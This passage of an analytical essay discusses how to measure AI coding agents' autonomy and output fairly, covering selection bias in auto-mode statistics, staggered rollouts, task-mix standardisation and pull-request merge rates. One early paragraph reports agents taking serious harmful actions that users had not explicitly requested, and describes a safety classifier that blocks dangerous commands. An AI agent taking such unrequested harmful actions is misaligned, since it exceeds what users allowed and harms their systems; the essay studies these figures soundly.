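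Anthropic may instead have compared the same people before and after they adopted auto mode. In that case lasting differences between people can't explain the 25%, but timing still could, since someone starting a big project has a good reason to turn on auto mode that week. Auto mode could also plausibly cause a gain, because an agent that doesn't wait for approvals finishes sooner. The published figure isn't enough to tell how much of the 25% auto mode caused.

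Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, before the default changed. It had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

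Selection could account for this gap. People working on live systems may keep manual approval because their work is dangerous, so their sessions offer more chances to do serious damage. Flagging could also differ between modes. Even if 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, flagging could catch more of them in one mode than in the other.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
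|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The two modes are equally dangerous in this example, but the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because they run longer and contain more actions. Anthropic notes that the gap held at every severity level it tested, but extra harmless flags could also produce that pattern, because they would lower the auto-mode rate by the same factor at every level. The share of all sessions flagged in each mode would show whether this explanation is correct.

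Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that auto mode missed. Both judged the same commands, so a difference in who chooses auto mode can't explain the result. But the experiment measures how often each catches a planted command, so it supports the direction of the gap in real sessions but doesn't confirm its size.

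### OpenAI's staff and its outside users

Johnston and colleagues compare OpenAI's own workers with outside users of Codex, who have access to similar technology.

| In the week to June 11, 2026 | OpenAI staff | Users at customer organisations | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran two or more agents at once | 89.3% | 32.6% | 36.1% |
| Used at least one skill, a reusable set of instructions | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

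The researchers argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use would be similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the differences to context, such as access to files, training and management expectations. But the people also differ, since those who join OpenAI are probably more interested in AI, and more skilled with it, than the average office worker even before the company trains them.

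Hiring can't easily explain how quickly Codex use grew inside OpenAI. In January 2026, Codex produced almost none of the text that the company's legal and recruiting staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT. Its share reached about 20% by early April and roughly 75% within another month. Most of these staff must have been the same people throughout, so something about their situation changed. The product was improving and OpenAI was running training sessions, and the data doesn't separate their effects. Another company that copied the training might therefore see a smaller change.

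Selection can also make the gap between OpenAI's staff and its customers look too small. Nearly all OpenAI staff use Codex, but only 17.3% of active ChatGPT and Codex users at customer organisations used it in a 28-day period, and they are presumably the keener ones. The 32.6% who ran agents in parallel are a share of those Codex users. As a share of all the active users, they are no more than about 6% (17.3% × 32.6%), which makes the gap at least 16-fold instead of less than threefold.

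The consent gate affects Johnston and colleagues' estimates of task length, which come only from individual accounts that allow training on their data. In that sample, 25.6% of users made at least one eight-hour request in May. If 70% of individual users allow training, the share among all individual users could be anywhere from 18%, if nobody outside the sample made such a request, to 48%, if everyone outside it did.

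However, consent is a poor explanation for the rise from 2.1% in December, because the share among the other 30% would have to have fallen by 55 points for the share among all users to stay flat until May. But the people in the sample may have changed, because the number of Codex users grew so quickly.

### Comparing all users before and after a default change

The simplest remedy is to ignore which mode people chose. When a default changes, the vendor compares the rate for all users before and after the change. In product C the rate is 72% both times, which correctly shows that the mode has no effect.

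If the mode does have an effect, the change in the overall rate understates it, because some people were already using the mode. Dividing by the change in use corrects for this:

$$\text{effect of the mode} = \frac{R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}}{w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}}$$

R is the success rate over all sessions and w is the share of sessions in automatic mode. Suppose automatic mode adds five percentage points to everyone's success rate.

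| | Mode does nothing | Mode adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode, while optional | 84% | 89% |
| Other modes, while automatic is optional | 67% | 67% |
| All users, before the change | 72% | 73.5% |
| All users, after the change | 72% | 77% |

In the last column, comparing the modes gives an effect of 22 points, more than four times the true effect. Comparing all users gives 3.5 points, and dividing that by the 70-point rise in use gives the correct 5. The success rate in automatic mode still falls from 89% to 77%, even though the mode helps everyone who uses it.

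This method needs a rate for all users, the share of sessions in each mode and a period in which nothing else changed. For Anthropic's August 14 change on the Pro plan, that period starts only one week before the change, when classifier charges ended, and lasts until about five weeks after it, when the default model changed. The averages before and after the change must both include people who had set their own default.

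### Staggered rollouts

A staged rollout provides a comparison group that experiences the same seasons, news and model releases. Enterprise customers kept the opt-in arrangement for about six weeks after August 14, so Anthropic could subtract the change in their hands-off rate from the change among Team customers. Suppose the rate rises from 30% to 50% on the Team plan and from 30% to 34% on Enterprise. The new default then accounts for 16 of the 20 points, if the rates on both plans would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is uncertain, because Enterprise customers are often larger, some of their administrators had already switched on auto mode, and they still paid for the classifier.

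*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Vasilescu, 2025) uses this method, called difference-in-differences, to compare open-source projects that adopted Cursor at different dates with similar projects that never adopted it. The method cancels out differences between the two groups that stay constant over time. But the projects chose when to adopt, so if a team took up Cursor just before a planned burst of work, Cursor would seem to have made the team faster.

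When a vendor changes the default for everyone, the result doesn't depend on which developers would have chosen the agent. The Chicago study that Schulz describes found that organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default, relative to organisations that weren't using Cursor. That result still depends on which organisations had chosen Cursor, since early adopters may have been growing faster anyway. Cursor's vendor also published the summary of the study and benefits from the result.

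A vendor can learn more from its own rollout by randomizing the order in which accounts receive the new default. This adds little work if the vendor already planned to release the change gradually.

### Randomised offers

Randomly choosing who gets an offer separates the effect of a default from the effect of the people who would have chosen the mode anyway. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) did this with electricity customers in Sacramento, California, in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*. They randomly invited some households to join a plan with higher prices at peak times, and enrolled others automatically but let them leave. About 20% of the invited households joined, while over 90% of those enrolled automatically stayed. The households that stayed but wouldn't have joined by choice cut their peak consumption by about half as much as volunteers did.

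If each volunteer's response counts as 1, inviting 100 households, of which 20 volunteer, produces a total response of 20. Enrolling 100 households automatically produces a total of 55, with 20 from the households that would have volunteered and 35 from 70 passive households, which respond half as much on average. The total nearly triples, but the average across the 90 enrolled households is 0.61, down from 1 among volunteers.

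If the same pattern holds for agents, a new default will raise autonomy less than we would expect from the rate among volunteers. The earlier example of a product that switched its default from manual to auto assumed that everyone in auto mode behaves alike, and its hands-off rate rose from 10.5% to 51.75%. If people who kept the default gained half as much from auto mode as those who chose it, the rate would reach about 31%. Electricity use and coding are very different, so the figure of half is only an illustration.

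To run such an experiment, a vendor needs random assignment, results for everyone assigned (including people who ignore the offer) and enough users. A common rule gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in a rate p:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the success rate is 72% and the autonomous mode adds five points, a default that raises use of the mode by 70 points produces a 3.5-point difference between groups, which takes about 2,600 users per group to detect. An invitation that raises use by only 20 points produces a one-point difference, which takes about 32,000 users per group.

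People can still undermine the assignment by refusing to take part. METR (2026) ran a trial in which 57 open-source developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Selection crept back in at several stages:

1. An increasing share of developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.
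2. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
3. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them.

Suppose AI saves a developer 50% of the time on a third of their tasks and 10% on the rest, and the developer keeps the first kind out of the trial. The trial would measure a saving of 10%, though the average across all tasks is 23%. METR estimated a saving of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low and a bad proxy for the real effect.

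METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks. If each developer were assigned to one condition for all their work, they would withhold fewer tasks, but more people would refuse to take part and effects would be harder to detect. A vendor testing approval modes can more easily randomise only the starting mode and let people switch. Fewer people would then have a reason to leave, because everyone could still use the mode they want.

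### Following the same users

When an experiment isn't possible, a vendor can track the same accounts over time. Anthropic could take everyone who reached 750 sessions and plot how often they auto-approved in their 10th, 100th and 750th. If the rate climbed from about 20% to 40%, those users changed their behaviour. If it was 40% from the start, the published curve rises because users who auto-approved less were more likely to leave.

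Comparing each person with themselves over time requires a stable identifier and enough history, and it removes only the differences between people that don't change. It can't separate the effect of growing trust from that of a new model, a harder project or a revised default in the same months. Companies' figures on their own staff have a similar limitation. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Selection probably explains less of this change than it would in a fast-growing public user base, because a company's staff is a steadier group. But an average over all staff includes people hired during the period and doesn't follow individuals.

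### Matching on experience

Matching compares people who resemble each other in everything except the mode they use. In product C, the figure is 90% in both modes for experienced users and 60% in both modes for new users, so matching users by experience removes the 17-point gap.

It disappears only because the vendor knows exactly who is experienced. Suppose that its records put 20% of each group in the wrong category.

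| Category in the vendor's records | Automatic mode | Other modes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experienced" | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| "New" | 75% | 62% | 13 points |

Although the records are right four times out of five, about three-quarters of the false gap remains. A vendor that matches on a crude measure of experience, such as account age, therefore removes less of the selection effect than it seems to.

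Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code uses a more thorough version. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript, and the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Sessions rated novice reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or above. The researchers say the matching only partly addresses the concern that experts differ in other ways.

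Another weakness of the rating is that it comes from the same transcript as the outcome. It depends partly on whether the user tends to correct Claude or the reverse, so a session that goes badly may make the user look less expert. A vendor comparing approval modes can avoid this by measuring experience before the session begins, using data such as the number of earlier sessions the person ran and the share that succeeded.

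## Adjusting for different kinds of work

Even if two products have the same kind of users, those users may give each product different work. Agents usually finish small tasks unaided more often than large ones, so a product that receives mostly small tasks will tend to have a higher hands-off rate. Suppose the vendors of products A and B each sort their 1,000 sessions into small tasks, such as the auth.ts fix, and large ones, such as redesigning a login page.

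| | A: sessions | A: hands-off | B: sessions | B: hands-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks | 800 | 560 (70%) | 300 | 225 (75%) |
| Large tasks | 200 | 60 (30%) | 700 | 245 (35%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 1,000 | 470 (47%) |

B's rate is 5 points higher than A's on both small and large tasks, yet A's overall rate is 15 points higher than B's because small tasks make up 80% of A's sessions but only 30% of B's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which also appeared in the split by approval mode. The paradox can occur only if the two products differ in task mix, the share of each kind of work, and some kinds of work have higher rates than others.

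### Giving both products the same mix

Standardisation recomputes each product's rate as if both had the same task mix. Demographers use it to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a standard mix, such as half small tasks and half large ones.
2. Multiply each product's rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of the standard mix.
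3. Add up the results for each product.

A's standardised rate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50%, and B's is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 35 = 55%. The 95% margin of error on this 5-point difference is about 4.7 points if the sessions are independent, so B's lead is only just statistically significant. Large tasks make up half the weight in A's standardised rate, but A has only 200 of them.

Buyers can use their own task mix as the standard. If 60% of a buyer's 1,000 monthly sessions are small tasks, the expected share of unattended sessions is 54% with A and 59% with B. That is about 50 more unattended sessions a month with B, whereas a buyer would expect 150 more with A based on the headline rates.

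The comparison is still possible if only one vendor publishes a rate for each kind of task, as long as the other publishes its total and its task mix. For example, applying B's rates to A's mix gives 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35 = 67%, which is 5 points above A's actual 62%.

### Splitting the 15-point gap

The American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 that divides the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates inside each group:

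$$R_A - R_B = \sum_g (w_{A,g} - w_{B,g})\,\frac{r_{A,g} + r_{B,g}}{2} + \sum_g (r_{A,g} - r_{B,g})\,\frac{w_{A,g} + w_{B,g}}{2}$$

As before, w is a group's share of sessions and r is its rate. The first sum is the mix part and the second is the rates part.

| | Small tasks | Large tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share minus B's | 80% − 30% = +50 points | 20% − 70% = −50 points | |
| Average of the two rates | (70% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 72.5% | (30% + 35%) ÷ 2 = 32.5% | |
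| Mix part | +36.25 | −16.25 | +20 points |
| A's rate minus B's | −5 points | −5 points | |
| Average of the two shares | (80% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 55% | (20% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 45% | |
| Rates part | −2.75 | −2.25 | −5 points |

A's easier mix contributes 20 points and its lower rates take away 5, which gives the published gap of 15 points.

With the same method applied to the earlier split by approval mode, A's larger share of auto-mode sessions accounts for about 18 points of the gap and its rates for −3. The 20 points from the mix of task sizes and the 18 from the mix of approval modes can't be added, because their sum is more than twice the whole gap. They probably overlap, since people may be more willing to use auto mode for small tasks. To separate them, both vendors would need to publish rates for all four combinations of task size and mode.

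The split doesn't show why the mixes differ. People may give A few large tasks because they have learned that it handles them badly. In that case A's mix partly reflects a weakness of the product, and its 30% on large tasks probably overstates how well it handles large tasks in general, since users would give it only the ones they expected it to manage.

### Choosing the standard mix

B leads by exactly 5 points under any standard mix because it leads by 5 points on each kind of task. The mix changes only the rates themselves, which are 62% for A and 67% for B under A's mix, and 42% and 47% under B's.

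The standardised lead is a weighted average of the leads on each kind of task, so it falls between the smallest and the largest. If B led by 2 points on small tasks and 15 on large ones, its standardised lead could be from 2 to 15 points, depending on the mix. Changing the mix can put the other product ahead only if each product leads on at least one kind of task. Suppose product D has a hands-off rate of 65% on small tasks and 40% on large ones.

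| Small tasks in the standard mix | A | D | D's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 60% | −2 points |
| 67% | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | +2.5 points |
| 30% | 42% | 47.5% | +5.5 points |

A vendor that chose the standard task mix after seeing these numbers could put either product ahead. The most useful result is the point where the two rates are equal, which is at two-thirds small tasks. A buyer with a larger share of small tasks would see a higher rate with A, and a buyer with a smaller share would see a higher rate with D.

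Kitagawa's method also involves a choice of standard, because it calculates the rates part using the average of the two products' mixes. If D had B's mix of tasks, its overall rate would be 47.5%. The difference in mix contributes 20 points to A's 14.5-point lead if calculated with A's rates, and 12.5 points if calculated with D's. Kitagawa's method uses the average of the two products' rates, which gives the midpoint, 16.25 points.

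### How much real mixes differ

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and Anthropic found no other field with more than a few percent. Claude Code is even more concentrated, with about 56% of its sessions spent writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code. A general-purpose agent can have a very different mix. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) classified 100,000 requests to Computer, an agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Only 13.8% concerned software and IT, while 10.8% concerned finance and investing and 7.6% marketing and sales.

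The mix of work within one product also changes over time. Anthropic's June study of Claude Code classifies each session by the activity that best describes its purpose.

| Activity | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |
| Everything else | About 43% | About 40% |

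About 17% of sessions moved from one row to another. A change in mix can shift the overall rate by at most the share that moved times the largest gap between the groups' rates. If hands-off rates differed by as much as 40 points between activities, as they do between small and large tasks in the example, this change could shift Claude Code's overall rate by up to about 7 points. For A and B, half of the mix differs and the gap is 40 points, which gives the full 20 points. A reader can therefore estimate the maximum effect of the mix without knowing the rate for each activity, though movements hidden inside "everything else" could add to it.

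Standardising by activity wouldn't remove every change in the work. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The estimate rose by about 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it, so a typical debugging session was probably a larger job in April than in October.

For Codex, Johnston and colleagues describe both the tasks and the people. Software work is the most common use among individual users, customer organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Customer organisations concentrate more on writing and understanding code, while OpenAI's staff do more research, business-function work and engineering operations. The paper also labels each outside user by the kind of request they make most often. Adding up its detailed categories gives these approximate shares:

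| Codex users outside OpenAI | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 68% | 59% |
| Other knowledge workers | 26% | 30% |
| Personal use | 4% | 8% |

The shares don't reach 100% because of rounding and because the paper leaves out very small categories.

These are shares of users, so they can't serve as weights for a rate per session. The paper's breakdown by job title uses shares of the text that Codex generates, which are also the wrong weights. If a large task in product A generated ten times as much text as a small one, large tasks would account for 20% of A's sessions but 71% of its text. Weighting by text would lower A's 62% to 41%.

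### Comparing the same request in two products

Yang and colleagues compared the same request in two Perplexity products instead of reweighting groups of tasks. Search answers questions with cited sources, while Computer can also run code, operate websites and create files.

People have good reasons to send different work to each. The paper assumes that every task has a fixed cost, f, for writing the request and checking the result, and a cost per step, m. An agent has a higher fixed cost than a chatbot but a lower cost per step, so it is cheaper for any task with more steps than

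$$s^{*} = \frac{f_{\text{agent}} - f_{\text{chat}}}{m_{\text{chat}} - m_{\text{agent}}}$$

In the paper's numerical example, the agent has a fixed cost of 18 and a cost of 1 per step, while the alternative has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 17 per step. The threshold is then 17 ÷ 16, or about 1.06 steps, so the agent is cheaper for any task with two or more steps. Perplexity's data shows this kind of sorting. Among 5,000 people who used both products, 50% of sampled Computer requests asked for something new, such as a report or a program, compared with 26% of Search requests.

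To remove this difference, the researchers matched requests in five steps:

1. They drew 100,000 people who had used both products between February 27 and May 27, 2026.
2. They kept only the Computer sessions in which the agent used at least one execution tool, for example to run code or write a file.
3. They converted the opening request of each session into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared each person's Computer requests with up to 100 of the same person's Search requests.
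4. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is identical. This allows for little more than differences in punctuation and spacing.
5. They sampled 10,000 of these pairs, which came from 8,357 people.

Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds, a ratio of about 48. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. The ratio ranged from 26 for science to 75 for local information, so even the matched result depends on the mix of subjects in the sample.

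Comparing hands-off rates would probably give the opposite result. Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search, and its sessions averaged 5.3 user messages, compared with 2.8 for Search. An agent that does far more work has more occasions to ask for input, so a hands-off rate doesn't measure how much the agent did, even when the tasks are matched.

Matching on the same person and the same opening request removes many differences, but some selection remains. People may send a request to Computer because Search's answer disappointed them, and the pairs would then over-represent work that suits Computer. The second step also filters only the Computer sessions, dropping those that used no execution tool. If a fifth of matched Computer sessions had been dropped this way and had lasted a minute each, including them would have cut the average from 26 minutes to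 21. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* considers the matching sound but points out that it can't remove the researchers' interest in the outcome.

Rival vendors can't match requests this way because neither can see the other's logs. A company that uses both products could search its own logs for similar requests, though people seldom give the same job to two agents. Running the same test suite on both products avoids the need to find matching requests.

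### A common list of task types

Standardisation requires both vendors to sort work into the same types. The published lists of work types for Claude Code and Codex are similar enough to be roughly matched.

| Shared type | Claude Code activity | Codex category |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Building something new | Code Implementation, apart from Bug Fixing |
| Fixing | Fixing something broken | Bug Fixing, a part of Code Implementation |
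| Testing | Testing code | Testing, a part of Code Validation |
| Understanding and planning | Two separate activities | Code Understanding, which includes planning |
| Operating | Operating software | Engineering Operations |
| Analysis and writing | Analysing data; writing documents and presentations | Data Analysis; Knowledge Artifacts |
| No clear match | Orchestrating other agents | Research; Collaboration |

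The translation works only with OpenAI's more detailed categories, because its top-level Code Implementation combines building and fixing. Some jobs would still fall into different types. "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" is fixing under Anthropic's list, but under OpenAI's it could be Bug Fixing or Testing, depending on whether the fault is in the program or the tests. Anthropic also assigns one activity to a whole session, while OpenAI classifies each request. A session that builds a page and then repairs it would count once for Claude Code and at least twice for Codex.

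### Judging difficulty before the work starts

Tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty, so vendors also need to sort them by size. The easiest measures of size, such as tool calls or run length, depend on how well the agent performed. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* warns that raw action counts depend heavily on the actions available to an agent and how it approaches the work.

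Suppose a product receives 500 small tasks and 500 large ones, and its hands-off rate is 70% on the small tasks and 30% on the large ones. The agent struggles on 100 of the small tasks, making dozens of tool calls and needing help. If the vendor classifies every long run as a large task, it will count these 100 failures in the large group.

| | Sorted by the request | Sorted by tool calls |
|---|---|---|
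| Small tasks | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 400 (87.5%) |
| Large tasks | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Standardised to an even mix | 50% | 56% |

The agent's struggles have raised its standardised rate by 6 points.

The choice of measure can greatly change estimates of time saved, as Yang and colleagues' two methods show. The first assigns a human time to each action Computer took, such as 5 minutes for a terminal command and 15 for writing a file, so an agent that runs ten commands where five would do appears to save more human time. In the second, a language model estimated the time from the request alone. Averaged over all tasks, the two methods gave fairly close estimates of the time a person would need with Search alone, at 269 and 227 minutes. For programming, however, Computer with human oversight appeared 12 times as fast by the first method and 5.4 times as fast by the second.

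Johnston and colleagues avoid most of this problem by estimating human time from the request and assigning categories by the outcome the user asked for, regardless of which tools the agent used. Anthropic's classifier reads the whole transcript, so a session where Claude breaks and then repairs something might count as fixing. Part of the fall in debugging from 33% to 19% could therefore come from models making fewer mistakes.

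You can't always tell from a request how difficult the task is. The auth.ts tests might fail because of a typing error or a rare timing fault that takes days to find. Random errors in sorting usually leave part of the mix effect in place, just as a crude measure of experience leaves part of the selection effect.

### Small groups and tasks that only one product has

Sorting sessions into detailed categories quickly produces groups too small to use. Ten task types, three levels of difficulty and three approval modes make 90 groups, so 1,000 sessions would average about 11 per group. A rate from 11 sessions has a margin of error of up to 30 percentage points.

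Vendors also withhold data on small groups to protect customers' privacy. Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few tool calls or customers, and Johnston and colleagues omit user types that make up less than 0.3% of accounts. Readers can still calculate upper and lower limits for the standardised rate. If the published groups cover 95% of the standard mix and contribute 48 points to the rate, the full rate is between 48% and 53%. A vendor can remove this uncertainty by calculating the rate internally with an agreed mix and publishing only the total, which doesn't expose any small group.

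If a product has no sessions of some type, standardisation has no rate to reweight for that type. How often this happens depends on how detailed the list of types is. Yang and colleagues used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to sort one Computer request and one Search request from each of 5,000 people. O*NET describes work at several levels of detail.

| Labels in the list | Computer requests with an activity that never appears in the Search sample |
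|---|---|
| 37 | Almost none |
| 332 | Under 1% |
| 2,087 | 5% |
| 18,796 | 23% |

The 23% is partly due to the sample size. The 5,000 Search requests averaged 2.38 labels each at the most detailed level, or about 11,900 in total, so more than a third of the 18,796 labels couldn't have appeared even if none had been repeated.

When one product is never used for some type of work, vendors can restrict the comparison to the types that both products have and report how much of each product's work this covers. Suppose B's users also ran 300 sessions of database migrations, which nobody gives to A. The standardised rates of 50% and 55% would still be valid for small and large tasks, but would cover all of A's sessions and only 77% of B's.

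## Counting what became of the work

A hands-off session shows that nobody intervened, but not that anyone used the result. Suppose an agent repairs the wrong part of auth.ts, and the developer gives up on the agent and fixes the tests by hand. That session counts as hands-off, but it wouldn't if the developer had sent one more message to correct the agent and then used its fix.

Disposition is what became of a piece of agent work. It has four possible values:

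- Kept: people used the work as the agent left it, and it was still in place after a set period.
- Changed: people used it after editing it.
- Discarded: nobody used it.
- Reverted: people used it and later undid it.

Suppose all of A's and B's sessions produce code, and each vendor checks whether people merged the code from hands-off sessions and whether they reverted it within 30 days.

| | A | B |
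|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hands-off | 620 | 470 |
| Hands-off and merged | 310 | 376 |
| Reverted within 30 days | 31 | 19 |
| Kept | 279 | 357 |
| Kept, as a share of all sessions | 27.9% | 35.7% |

A's hands-off rate is 15 points higher than B's, but people discarded half of A's hands-off work and a fifth of B's. When only kept work is counted, B leads by about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A buyer with 1,000 sessions a month would get about 78 more usable unattended results from B.

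The example assumes that nobody edited the merged code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found human intervention in 15.4% of merges in popular open-source projects, but did not measure how much work the intervention took. If people had rewritten 80 of B's kept sessions and none of A's, A would be ahead again, by 279 to 277. Vendors should therefore publish the amount of work that people changed as a separate number.

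### Pull requests as public evidence

Outsiders can't see what happens to code in private projects, but in public GitHub projects they can count how many of an agent's pull requests people merge. LogicStar's public dashboard, *Agents in the Wild*, has tracked these pull requests since May 2025. Its running totals give two different rates for each product.

| Product | Opened | Closed | Merged | Merged ÷ closed | Merged ÷ opened |
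|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,079,554 | 1,928,476 | 1,800,742 | 93.4% | 86.6% |
| Cursor | 204,823 | 134,423 | 112,562 | 83.7% | 55.0% |
| Copilot | 320,077 | 258,260 | 199,988 | 77.4% | 62.5% |

Cursor has a higher merge rate than Copilot as a share of closed pull requests, but a lower one as a share of all those opened. LogicStar divides by closed requests because an open one may be under review or forgotten. About a third of Cursor's pull requests were still open. Depending on what happens to the open requests, Cursor's final rate could be from 55% to 89%, and Copilot's from 62% to 82%, so we can't tell from these totals which will be higher. Following every request opened in one month for the same number of days would give a fairer comparison.

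Codex leads on both rates, but products also open pull requests at different stages of the work. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025), Copilot opened a draft as soon as it started a task. LogicStar reports that Codex opens one only after a person approves the work. Suppose users of two products each assign 100 tasks and merge 50 of the results. A product that opens a pull request at the start of each task has a merge rate of 50%. If the other product's users discard 40 results before a pull request is opened, it opens only 60 and has a merge rate of 83%. Codex's users would need to discard only about 28% of tasks this way for its 86.6% merge rate to equal 62.5% of assigned tasks, the same as Copilot's.

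The denominator of Copilot's merge rate changed in 2026. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that the agent could work without opening a pull request, so users can now discard its work privately too. But tasks sent from tools such as Slack and Jira still open a pull request directly, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, so the merge rate now depends partly on where users make their requests.

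Published rankings also disagree. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counted 33,596 agent pull requests and ranked Claude Code third by merge rate, at 59.0%, behind Codex at 82.6% and Cursor at 65.2%. Its Claude Code figure rests on only 459 requests. Six months later, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people were more likely to merge Claude's pull requests than Cursor's or Copilot's. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), with data to December 1, gives Claude Code 91.1% and Codex 84.7%. Its 67.6% for Copilot deserves little weight because the tracking signal has probably broken. The report's table shows Copilot's weekly pull requests falling by 99% in four weeks, while its text describes a halving.

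The kind of work affects these rates as much as it affects hands-off rates. Across 7,156 pull requests, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a 29-point gap in acceptance between task types. Claude Code led on documentation and new features, and Cursor led on fixes. A single project can also change the rate. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that people accepted 74% of Copilot's performance fixes in a category of server and client software. One project had merged 15 of its 16 Copilot performance fixes, and without that project the rate was 65%.

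A merge doesn't always mean that a second person reviewed the code. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in projects that had at least ten stars or belonged to an organisation, and 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. The author may have read the code carefully, but the public record doesn't show it.

### Verified success

A vendor can also judge the outcome from the session itself. In its study of expertise, Anthropic used classifiers in two stages:

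1. One classifier read the transcript and decided whether the person had succeeded, partially succeeded or failed. The analysis left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.
2. Another looked for evidence of success, such as a matching commit (a saved set of code changes), passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

A session counts as a verified success only if it is judged successful and there is at least one piece of hard evidence. If partial successes also count and no evidence is required, the success rate rises from 15% to 77% for sessions rated novice, and from 28–33% to 91–92% for those rated intermediate or above.

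None of these percentages measures how much of the work people kept. Anthropic says it can't see whether people later use or discard the code. The auth.ts job counts as a verified success once the tests pass, even if the developer deletes the fix the next morning. But someone who takes a finished report and says nothing may leave no hard evidence that the work succeeded. Anthropic suggests this could be one reason managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, since managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

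The same study shows how failures can raise a hands-off rate. Among novice-rated sessions that ran into trouble, 19% ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A failed session counts as hands-off if the person left without replying or approving anything.

### Activity and output

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it, and measures taken at the early stages grow fastest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

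| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A vendor could therefore report either a seventeenfold or a 30% increase for the same developers. The smaller increase in releases doesn't prove that people discarded the extra code, because each release may contain more changes than before. The researchers attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They also found more new apps in the main marketplaces, but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. Either the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

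*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%. If those rates apply to the start and end of the period, unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about 2 a month to between 6 and 7.

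The company's later signals were reassuring. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the 7 and 14 days after merging AI-written code, its authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. However, people have to notice a fault before they can revert it, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but say their checks don't show the value of the added code.

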